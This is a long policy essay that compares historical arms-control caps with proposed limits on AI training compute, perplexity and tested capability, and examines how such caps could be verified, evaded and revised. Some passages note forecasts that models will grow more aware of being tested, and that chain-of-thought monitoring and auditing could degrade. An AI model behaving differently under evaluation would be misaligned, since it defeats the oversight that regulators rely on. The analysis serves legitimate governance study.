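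| Iran's enrichment | Yes: inspectors measured a 1 percent excess | Partly: deep access to nuclear plants, little to military bases | Yes: one state | No: enrichment kept a bomb within reach | Partly: a commission settled disputes, but could not replace lost sanctions relief | 3 | Held for three and a half years |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 to 2017 | No: agencies relied on scientists' own descriptions | Yes: reviewers read proposals | Partly: few laboratories did the work, but more could | Partly: few projects, but their scientists valued them | Yes: officials could change it without a law | 3 | Lifted, and later reimposed in a stricter form |
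| Recombinant DNA | Partly: publication and rumor exposed some breaches | Yes: local committees did most of the checking | No: many laboratories | No: scientists and companies were racing | Yes: NIH could amend the rules, though slowly | 2.5 | Mostly held until NIH relaxed it |
| Iraq's missile range | Partly: only while inspectors were there | No: Saddam feared they were helping plotters | Yes: one state | No: Iraq was designing longer-range missiles | Partly: inspectors added technical rules, but Iraq had no say | 2 | Exceeded while inspectors were away |
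| Computer exports in the 1990s | Partly: visits located machines but did not show their use | Partly: officials had to visit buyers | No: ordinary parts soon caught up | No: buyers and sellers both wanted more | Yes: officials raised it repeatedly | 2 | The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years |

The scores match the outcomes only loosely. Iraq's missile limit and the computer thresholds have the lowest scores, and both did badly. The warship and nuclear test limits share the top score, and they restrained the states they covered for longer than most of the other limits did. But the recombinant DNA rules held better than expected from their score, and the chip ceiling and the Iran deal did worse than expected.

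All three exceptions depended on what the limited party got for complying. Biologists kept their grants, which mattered more to most of them than one forbidden experiment. Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018 and began to exceed its limits the next year. Chinese buyers got nothing in return for accepting slower chips, so they had a strong reason to look for ways around the limit. Coe and Vaynman's formula includes this reward as R. A cap that meets all five conditions can still fail if the reward disappears.

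### Do caps last only where nobody wants more?

Skeptics think the limits that last are mostly on things nobody needs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, doubts that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical" to their goals, and says the US government tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. It draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book argued that arms control must fail. Lamberth and Scharre agree that most successful bans cover weapons of little use, but think the claim that states never limit useful ones is too simple.

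The skeptics' claim can easily become circular, because if a limit lasts, one can say that nobody wanted to exceed it. A fair test requires evidence of what people planned, requested or paid for before the limit took effect.

Some of that evidence supports the skeptics. The superpowers finished testing their largest new warheads before the 150-kiloton limit began. The bird-flu researchers paused in 2012 after completing their most disputed experiments. The US Navy did not build up to its treaty allowance. When demand was strong and growing, as with computers in the 1990s, the limit rose.

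Other evidence suggests that limits can hold even when the parties have strong reasons to exceed them. In 1921 the United States and Japan were building many battleships, yet under the Washington Naval Treaty the Americans scrapped some that were more than half finished. The Soviet weapons ministry wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons above a megaton, but nobody has shown that it deliberately broke the treaty limit. Researchers racing to make insulin mostly kept to the recombinant DNA rules, and Walter Gilbert took his work to Britain to comply. Iran stayed within the limits of the nuclear deal for a year after the United States left it.

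Caps can therefore hold even where people want to exceed them, as long as they want something else more, such as money, sanctions relief or a rival's restraint. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that state B would arm without a deal, since otherwise the two states would not need one.

A government may also want a limit because it expects its rival to lose more. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage, often in the same negotiation. Nixon accepted the 150-kiloton limit partly because he expected it to restrain the Soviets more than the United States. Such a limit can last for years while each side believes it got the better deal.

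### How far the evidence goes

Eight cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, because five conditions with three possible scores each can combine in 243 ways. The cases also differ in kind, from treaties between enemies to terms on research grants, so a condition that mattered in one may not matter in another.

Historians also know more about limits that governments adopted than about proposals abandoned in private, which leave fewer records. A study of adopted limits alone will miss the conditions that stopped other proposals. Coe and Vaynman partly correct for this by including failed talks, such as those on a nuclear freeze in 1964. They show that talks on similar limits succeeded after satellites improved. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so these races are important but not necessarily typical.

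Anyone scoring these caps today knows how they turned out, and may judge a capability less valuable because nobody exceeded the limit on it. Undetected cheating distorts the record in the other direction because it counts as compliance.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a cap. The best substitute is a plan written before the cap. Such plans are most useful for warships, because navies had already ordered the ships they gave up. The evidence is weaker for nuclear tests, because more accurate missiles might have led the superpowers to give up most large tests anyway.

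## What an AI cap would count

No law in force in late 2026 appears to cap how capable an AI model may be. The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations only triggers duties. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, but it is still a bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not a law either. AI companies agreed in September to establish safety standards under it, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi.

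*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishes strict thresholds, which ban the activity above them, from regulated thresholds, which require a license or monitoring. Only a strict threshold is a performance cap. Recent proposals would cap the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, or what it can do in tests.

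### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, 130 of them would carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. Chips rarely run at full speed, and at half speed a developer would need about 260.

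The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to cap AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and could do smaller ones freely.

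The draft is much stricter than European law. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations is too small for the EU to presume systemic risk, but the coalition would forbid anyone to train another like it.

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so both exceed the limit. People could keep using such models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. The naval powers set a looser limit in 1922, which let them go on building ships slightly larger than nearly all the ones they had.

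A developer first pretrains a language model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems, which is called post-training. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for post-training. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for pretraining and 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training. The total of 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> is under the overall limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, but the post-training is twice its own limit. Without the post-training limit, developers could use up to 10<sup>24</sup> operations to improve one of the larger models that already exist.

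Only four of the eight proposals name thresholds. The table identifies them by lead author. Aguirre's is *Keep the Future Human*, which calls for a hard cap on computation.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (operations) | License or monitoring above (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Al Ramiah | 10<sup>25</sup> | None given |
| Miotti | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
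| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a thousandfold difference in a little over six years.

Miotti would also ban processing speeds above 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, and Aguirre speeds above 10<sup>20</sup>. If these limits applied to the computer used for training, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take at least 116 days at Aguirre's limit and more than three years at Miotti's. The delay would give other governments some warning, as breakout time did in the Iran deal.

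Some proposals would let only a public body develop large models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Miotti and Wasil under which only a multinational consortium could develop models using more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Training compute leaves out much of what makes a model capable. At the rate of algorithmic progress Scher and colleagues cite, a developer using 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match DeepSeek-R1 within about 15 months of the estimate, which is why their draft also restricts research on algorithms. "Reasoning" models also use more computation after training to work through a problem, and that doesn't count as training compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could weaken their plan.

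### Counting how well a model predicts

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. He argues that most AI techniques draw out an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He would therefore measure progress in AI by how good the predictor is.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Testers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, or loss.

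Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50 percent, then 10 percent, then 90 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 1.03. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, about 2.8, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on internal code that it had kept out of their training. The table lists those figures, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them, and one that Microsoft published for its own model on the same test. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

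| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% | Close to the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
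| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects major new abilities but does not know which |

Pachocki's "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" would hold until people's ability to monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read the reasoning steps a model writes down. Because a lower loss is better, a cap would set a minimum loss for any model developers train.

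He did not propose a number for the first limit, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no date either. His range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, extrapolated from earlier surprises. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he did not say what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Altman backed the idea of common limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

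Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms and cleaner data, which lower a model's loss even when the number of operations stays the same. In a personal post that thezvi quotes, an employee of METR, a group that tests AI models, argued that perplexity is a better guide than computation alone. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research, the employee wrote, seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

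### What a low score can hide

Pachocki listed four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

- Companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.
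- Nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect predictor could reach, since some of any text is unpredictable.

It is hard to space out a series of limits when the lowest possible loss is unknown. Suppose it is 0.60. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of its avoidable error. Halving the remainder takes the loss only to 0.65, and halving it again only to 0.625. If limits were set at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the second step would be far harder than the first, even though both are the same size, and the abilities gained could be much greater.

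A model with a lower loss can still get fewer answers right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models because it also rewards confidence. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51 percent every time gets all ten right, with a loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 99 percent on eight questions and 40 percent on the other two gets only eight right, but its loss is 0.19.

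Gains outside pretraining matter most for a cap. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, and OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A limit on loss set just below GPT-4's would therefore have allowed most of that progress. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss alone would have restrained OpenAI more in 2026 than in the three years before.

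The graph may be imperfect. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Raschka still finds it striking how well the scores track the models' apparent performance in practice.

### Models that cut text into different pieces

Companies also use different tokenizers, the software that divides text into tokens. Smaller tokens are usually easier to predict. The second half of a long word, for example, is often easy to predict from the first. A tokenizer that produces more of these easy predictions lowers the average loss without making the model any better at predicting the text.

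Suppose two companies test their models on the same 6,000 bytes of code. (A byte is roughly one character.)

| Model | Tokens in the text | Loss per token | Loss for the whole text | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 0.80 | 1,040 | 0.25 |
| B | 1,700 | 0.70 | 1,190 | 0.29 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but model A predicts the whole text better. If the industry banned any model with a loss below 0.75 per token, it would ban B and allow A. B's developer could then switch to a tokenizer that cut the text into 1,300 tokens. If the new model predicted the whole text equally well, its loss per token would rise to about 0.92, well above the banned range.

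The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A naive comparison of token counts would therefore put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy.

They were right about the arithmetic. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte, as in the last column. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, so the unit no longer depends on the tokenizer. Companies would still need a common test text, and choosing one is harder than changing the unit. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because both use the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft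 use the same test. A text made of OpenAI's code may also favor developers who train on similar code.

### Testing what a model can do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out five principles for AI legislation on November 30. One would create a conditional cap on ability. He calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks developers should slow down enough to proceed safely.

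Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the law would apply only to companies at the frontier. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds.

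A company could therefore build a more capable model if it had better safeguards, much as biologists in the 1970s could do riskier experiments in laboratories with higher containment levels. By contrast, the treaty draft would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, no matter how careful the developer was.

Another of Amodei's principles would require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of human control and national security. These tests measure danger most directly, and they can detect gains from post-training and reasoning that perplexity misses, but their results depend heavily on how hard the testers try.

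Suppose regulators choose 50 difficult biology tasks and block any model that completes 20 or more unless it has strong safeguards. One model completes 8 when testers simply ask it, 15 when it has a web browser and software for running experiments on a computer, and 24 after testers train it on similar tasks. The law would need to specify which result counts. A dangerous model could pass if the first result counted. Companies would object to using the last, arguing that ordinary users could never get such results, although a well-funded attacker who stole the model might.

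A test can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, which could make their behavior in tests less reliable. It could therefore be easier for an agency to show that a model has crossed a threshold than to prove that it has not.

### Limits set by comparison with people

A cap could also measure AI against human ability. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". This kind of limit is easy for the public to understand, and it would not loosen as computers improved.

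A cap on models that outperform people would be hard to apply, because a model may be far better than any person at mathematics and worse than a child at some everyday task. If the cap covered only models that beat people at every task, one weak skill could keep a very dangerous model legal. If beating people at any one task were enough, the cap would also cover pocket calculators. Legislators would have to name the tasks, choose whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert, and decide whether that person could use a computer.

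Liu's (2024) essay *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* connects perplexity with human ability through the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person. Liu explains that lowering a model's loss is equivalent to lengthening the time it could pass as a person, because each token gives a perfect judge a little evidence that it is a machine. On average, that evidence equals the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss.

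If the lowest possible loss is 0.60 and a model's loss is 0.70, the judge gains 0.10 units of evidence per token. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the judge needs about 3 units (the natural logarithm of 20), or about 30 tokens. If the lowest possible loss is really 0.69, the judge gains only 0.01 units per token and needs about 300 tokens.

This gives a loss score some meaning, but the answer depends on a minimum that nobody knows. Passing as human is also a poor measure of danger, since a model whose writing sounds mechanical could still find a flaw in a bank's software.

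### Limiting speed instead of level

Amodei's best-known proposal is a waiting period, which does not cap ability. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Under his plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.

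Suppose a company uses each model to build the next, and each takes 120 days to build. The company could build six models in two years, or three if it had to wait 90 days before starting each one. If faster AI research cut the building time to 30 days, the company could build 24 models without the wait and six with it. The waiting period would matter most when development was fastest, which is when people would most need time to study each new model.

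The real effect would be smaller than in this example, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A company could eventually reach any level of ability, however long the wait.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version, a 14-day wait after training ends, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and the delay could grow if the improvements are not ready.

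Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and wants a ban on AI that people cannot control. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, objects to limits on what finished models can do because companies would keep discovering better methods while the limits were in force. A company could then make a sudden jump in ability when the limits ended, or a rival could steal the accumulated knowledge and use it immediately. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. The treaty draft addresses the same concern by restricting research, which is far more intrusive than counting operations.

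### Tying the number to an inability argument

An inability argument already relies on a model failing chosen tasks, so a cap on tested capability could be tied directly to such an argument. Compute and perplexity can support the argument only indirectly. If every model below some level has failed the tests, a new model below that level will probably fail them too.

The indirect measures have one advantage, which is that developers know them earlier.

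| Quantity | When a developer can know it | Reflects better algorithms? | Reflects gains after pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | No | Only the extra operations |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Yes | No |
| Tested capability | Once the model can attempt the tasks | Yes | Yes, if testers draw them out |

Scher and colleagues argue that developers must stop before they train a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. A regulator could use tests to decide where the limit belongs, then set a number of operations or a training loss at which a run must stop before the model becomes dangerous. The Iran deal similarly needed several limits, because no one quantity determined how close the country was to a bomb.

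A cap on training operations needs a safety margin. Suppose tests first find a dangerous ability in a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and the operations needed for that ability fall to a third each year. A cap meant to stay safe for one year would have to start at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and one meant to stay safe for two years at about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, close to the treaty draft's number. These figures account only for more efficient training, so the cap would have to be lower still to allow for better tools and prompting.

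A margin in perplexity is harder to calculate. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.76 shows the dangerous ability after post-training, and one with a loss of 0.82 does not. The ability appears somewhere between the two, so a cautious regulator would set the minimum loss at 0.82. But the result holds only for the post-training methods the testers used. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 show how much these methods can add while the loss barely changes, so no fixed margin in loss would reliably cover a year of improvement. Testers would have to retest the best model at 0.82 with each new method.

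Tests need a margin too, so a regulator could set the threshold at 10 tasks out of 50 even if experts thought the danger began at 20. A wide margin would block some harmless models, and companies would have good evidence when they complained. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both took several times more computation to train than the treaty draft would allow, and people already use them. Scher and colleagues would accept blocking some harmless models because they think a limit set too high could be impossible to correct afterward.

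## How an AI cap could be checked, evaded and changed

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, along with buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors checking a cap on training would have physical things to look for. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, described how they could do this under the treaty draft he helped write, and acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to do some parts of it.

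### Finding the chips

Large data centers are easy to find because companies usually announce them and because they draw a lot of power. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses about as much as a town of 50,000 homes.

A strict cap is harder to check than a loose one because it also forbids smaller runs. The highest limit in the published proposals is 10<sup>27</sup> operations. To reach it in 90 days, a developer would need about 260,000 H100 chips running at half speed, which would draw as much power as a city. The treaty draft's limit is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would take about 260 of these chips over the same period.

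New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs many AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of their key components, and the Dutch company ASML builds essential manufacturing machines. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the main processors, but calls the figure speculative. Inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories.

For chips already sold, the draft relies on each government to make owners report any group of chips with the computing power of eight or more H100s (eight are worth $200,000 to $300,000). Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help, and one country could demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another. Scher thinks this would work for large data centers but is unsure about small ones.

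### Checking what the chips did

The same chips can run finished models, which the draft would allow, or train forbidden ones. Inspectors need to tell these uses apart, and Scher describes three ways to do it.

Chips could report their own work, which Scher considers the ideal. Current chips are not secure enough for this, because a government that owns them could tamper with them.

Inspectors could also limit training by slowing the links between groups of chips. In a common training method, each group processes different data, and the groups exchange their changes to the model after every step. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes two bytes, one exchange is 200 gigabytes and takes about 27 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second. Ten thousand steps would need 185 days for the exchanges alone. Running a finished model sends mostly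 text between groups, so the slow link would hardly affect it. But if engineers learned to compress the training exchanges a hundredfold, they would take less than two days.

In the third method, the owner gives inspectors records of its work, and they repeat parts of that work on other machines. Suppose a company divides its records into 1,000 pieces and falsifies 50. Inspectors who repeat the work in 45 randomly chosen pieces have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. They would learn nothing about chips that the company left out of its records.

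| Check | Position in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centers | Companies announce many sites | Small sites are easy to miss |
| Tracking chips | US export licenses cover sales to China and some other countries | Older and smuggled chips |
| Developers' own figures | European law attaches duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations; OpenAI and Microsoft have published some losses | Outsiders cannot easily confirm them |
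| Testing by outsiders | Groups such as METR test models; Amodei wants a law to require tests | Results depend on the testers' effort |
| Chips that report their own work | Research | Owners could tamper with them |
| Slower links between groups of chips | Proposal | Better ways of dividing up training |
| Repeating samples of the work | Proposal | Chips missing from the records |
| International inspectors | Proposal | Access to company and military secrets |

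Even checks that work well can expose the inspected country's secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and power data, the reports could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computers. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on, but he admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

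He expects this problem to make itself worse. Countries that fear spying will allow less access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

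### Ways around the limit

A developer could train a model in secret. Inspectors would have little time to find out, since the 260-chip run described above lasts only 90 days. Daley points out that inspectors get no warning if they discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model.

Developers could also divide the training between companies. Suppose a company in one country uses 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train a model, then passes it to a partner abroad that uses another 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> to train it further. Neither company has exceeded 10<sup>24</sup>, but the model has taken 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the operations used to train a model, whoever carried them out.

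Even that count misses some help from larger models. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the output of Western models. If they are right, R1 benefited from much computation that its total leaves out.

Developers can improve a model after its main training, and a limit on post-training would cover only some of those gains. It would not count the computation a model uses to reason for longer when people use it, though Daley notes that longer reasoning can add new abilities. Navies similarly increased the firing range of old battleships by tilting their guns higher.

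Tests could catch such gains, but a company that tests its own models has a reason not to try very hard. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting "further degradation" in the main ways of auditing AI behavior, around the level where Pachocki expects major new abilities. The tests could therefore become less reliable when regulators need them most. Outside testers would help, and so would random audits like those in the 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens.

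Finally, some developers may be outside the agreement. Even a deal between the United States and China would depend on other countries that host chips and rent out computing power. Scher's options for a country that refuses to join include sanctions and, at the extreme, destroying its data centers. Iran's experience suggests that bombing can damage a program without removing the knowledge behind it.

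### What the same computation buys later

Developers could also wait for better methods, which let them do more with the permitted computation. In the ImageNet estimate cited earlier, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. Scher and colleagues' treaty draft cites a faster fall for AI models, of two-thirds each year. The table shows how much computation a developer would need today to match what 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve later, and how far the cap would have to fall to prevent any gain.

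| Time since the cap began | Today's equivalent of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slower to faster rate | Cap needed to prevent any gain, slower to faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| One year | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

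After two years at either rate, a developer could stay within the cap and build a better model than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, both of which the cap would have forbidden at the start.

Neither rate is a reliable forecast. The slower one comes from image recognition, and AI may speed up the research. Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models, and that a series of AI-discovered breakthroughs could come as soon as 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If two years of progress at the faster rate happened in one year, the cap would become nine times looser in that year.

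Lowering the cap each year would make up for these gains, but it would also make the cap harder to check. Eight H100s running at half speed, the smallest group of chips the draft would track, would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. After two years of reductions, the cap would be 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which the same chips could reach in less than eleven months.

The draft would also restrict research on better methods. Scher calls this restriction one of the plan's weak points because other countries would find it hard to verify.

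### The dispute over arms control

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and founder of chip companies, reject the comparison with arms control, calling it a "category error" to apply "count-and-cap" rules to a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, help with a phishing attack, and an inspector would see no difference in the stock of chips. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, based on one author's conversation with it, and that they edited the text.

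Past limits have covered technologies with peaceful uses. Centrifuges make fuel for power plants as well as material for bombs, yet Iran accepted a limit on how many it could run, and inspectors counted them. The computer thresholds of the 1990s support Dodge and Hochberg's argument better, because ordinary machines soon exceeded them. Iran's known centrifuges were in a few plants, whereas anyone could buy a computer. Large-scale AI training is more like the centrifuges for now, but small training runs are more like the computers.

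Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, model files and engineering talent are not suited to inspections or ceilings. But they want much stricter export controls on chips and cloud services. The United States already limits how much computing power sellers may rent to Chinese companies. Export controls have the advantage that a government can impose them without its rival's consent. The government still has to know where the chips are, though, and that knowledge would also help it check a cap.

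Their second argument is that China would cheat. They say American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members could ignore it. They cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and the Soviet record in the Cold War.

The historical record partly supports them. Japan and Italy understated the weight of their warships, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program. But cheaters tended to stay close to a limit when larger breaches would have been easier to notice. The typical overweight cruiser was about 20 percent over the limit, and nobody has proved a deliberate Soviet breach of the 150-kiloton limit. An AI training run 20 percent over a cap would matter little. The greater danger would be a secret run far above it.

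Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other governments knew about Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, so better inspections would not have helped. Daley wants states to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on a series of responses, such as extra inspections and suspended access to each other's markets.

Dodge and Hochberg's third argument is that China is behind in models and hardware, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. How much it would help depends on where the cap is set. A cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would stop the leaders first and leave followers room to grow, while the draft's 10<sup>24</sup> would stop developers in both countries. The worry is reasonable, since the naval treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of America's tonnage when its economy was 18 percent the size of America's. That concession did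 little to hold back the United States because Congress did not fund even the ships the treaty allowed. American AI companies are spending as fast as they can, so a similar concession would hold them back more.

Supporters of a cap rely on there being few chip factories. Limits have held better when few parties could make the technology, and tracking centrifuge parts helped inspectors watch for secret plants in Iran. This advantage may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the half-life of the West's hold on chip production is five to ten years. China is building its own chip industry, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

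Chips also get past existing controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server makers about where machines with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Concentrated supply would make a cap easier to enforce at first, but governments would have to use that time to find the chips already sold.

Scher concedes that private companies build AI, that many people do not see it as dangerous, and that far more money is at stake than in most earlier agreements. He compares the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Comparing the size of a market with the value of a company exaggerates the gap, which Scher himself puts at roughly thirtyfold.

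He replies that superintelligence could destroy the country that built it, so a government that understood this would have less to gain by cheating. This depends on leaders believing that the danger is real. President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Settling for warning

Daley considers a weaker bargain more plausible. The United States and China would declare in advance any training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, but could make them as large as they liked. Neither side would give up progress, and both would be less likely to face a surprise.

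The naval powers tried a version of this in 1936, when they agreed to give four months' notice of new warships. Japan, the country that mattered most, did not join. The others still took its silence as a warning and raised their limit in 1938.

According to Daley, a leader who expects a small lead to become permanent might refuse even a warning agreement, because advance warning would only help the rival. Dodge and Hochberg come close to that position when they say that moving as quickly as possible is the only plausible way to keep America's technical advantage. A warning agreement is therefore most likely when neither side thinks it can win outright. It would also give both governments the monitoring experience they would need for a cap.

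### Rules for changing the limit

An AI cap would need to change more often than most earlier limits. The battleship limit stayed at 35,000 tons for 16 years, while a cap on computation could lose much of its effect in two years. Daley wants short, revisable cycles for testing inspection methods, whereas the scientists who developed the checks for the 1996 nuclear test ban took two decades.

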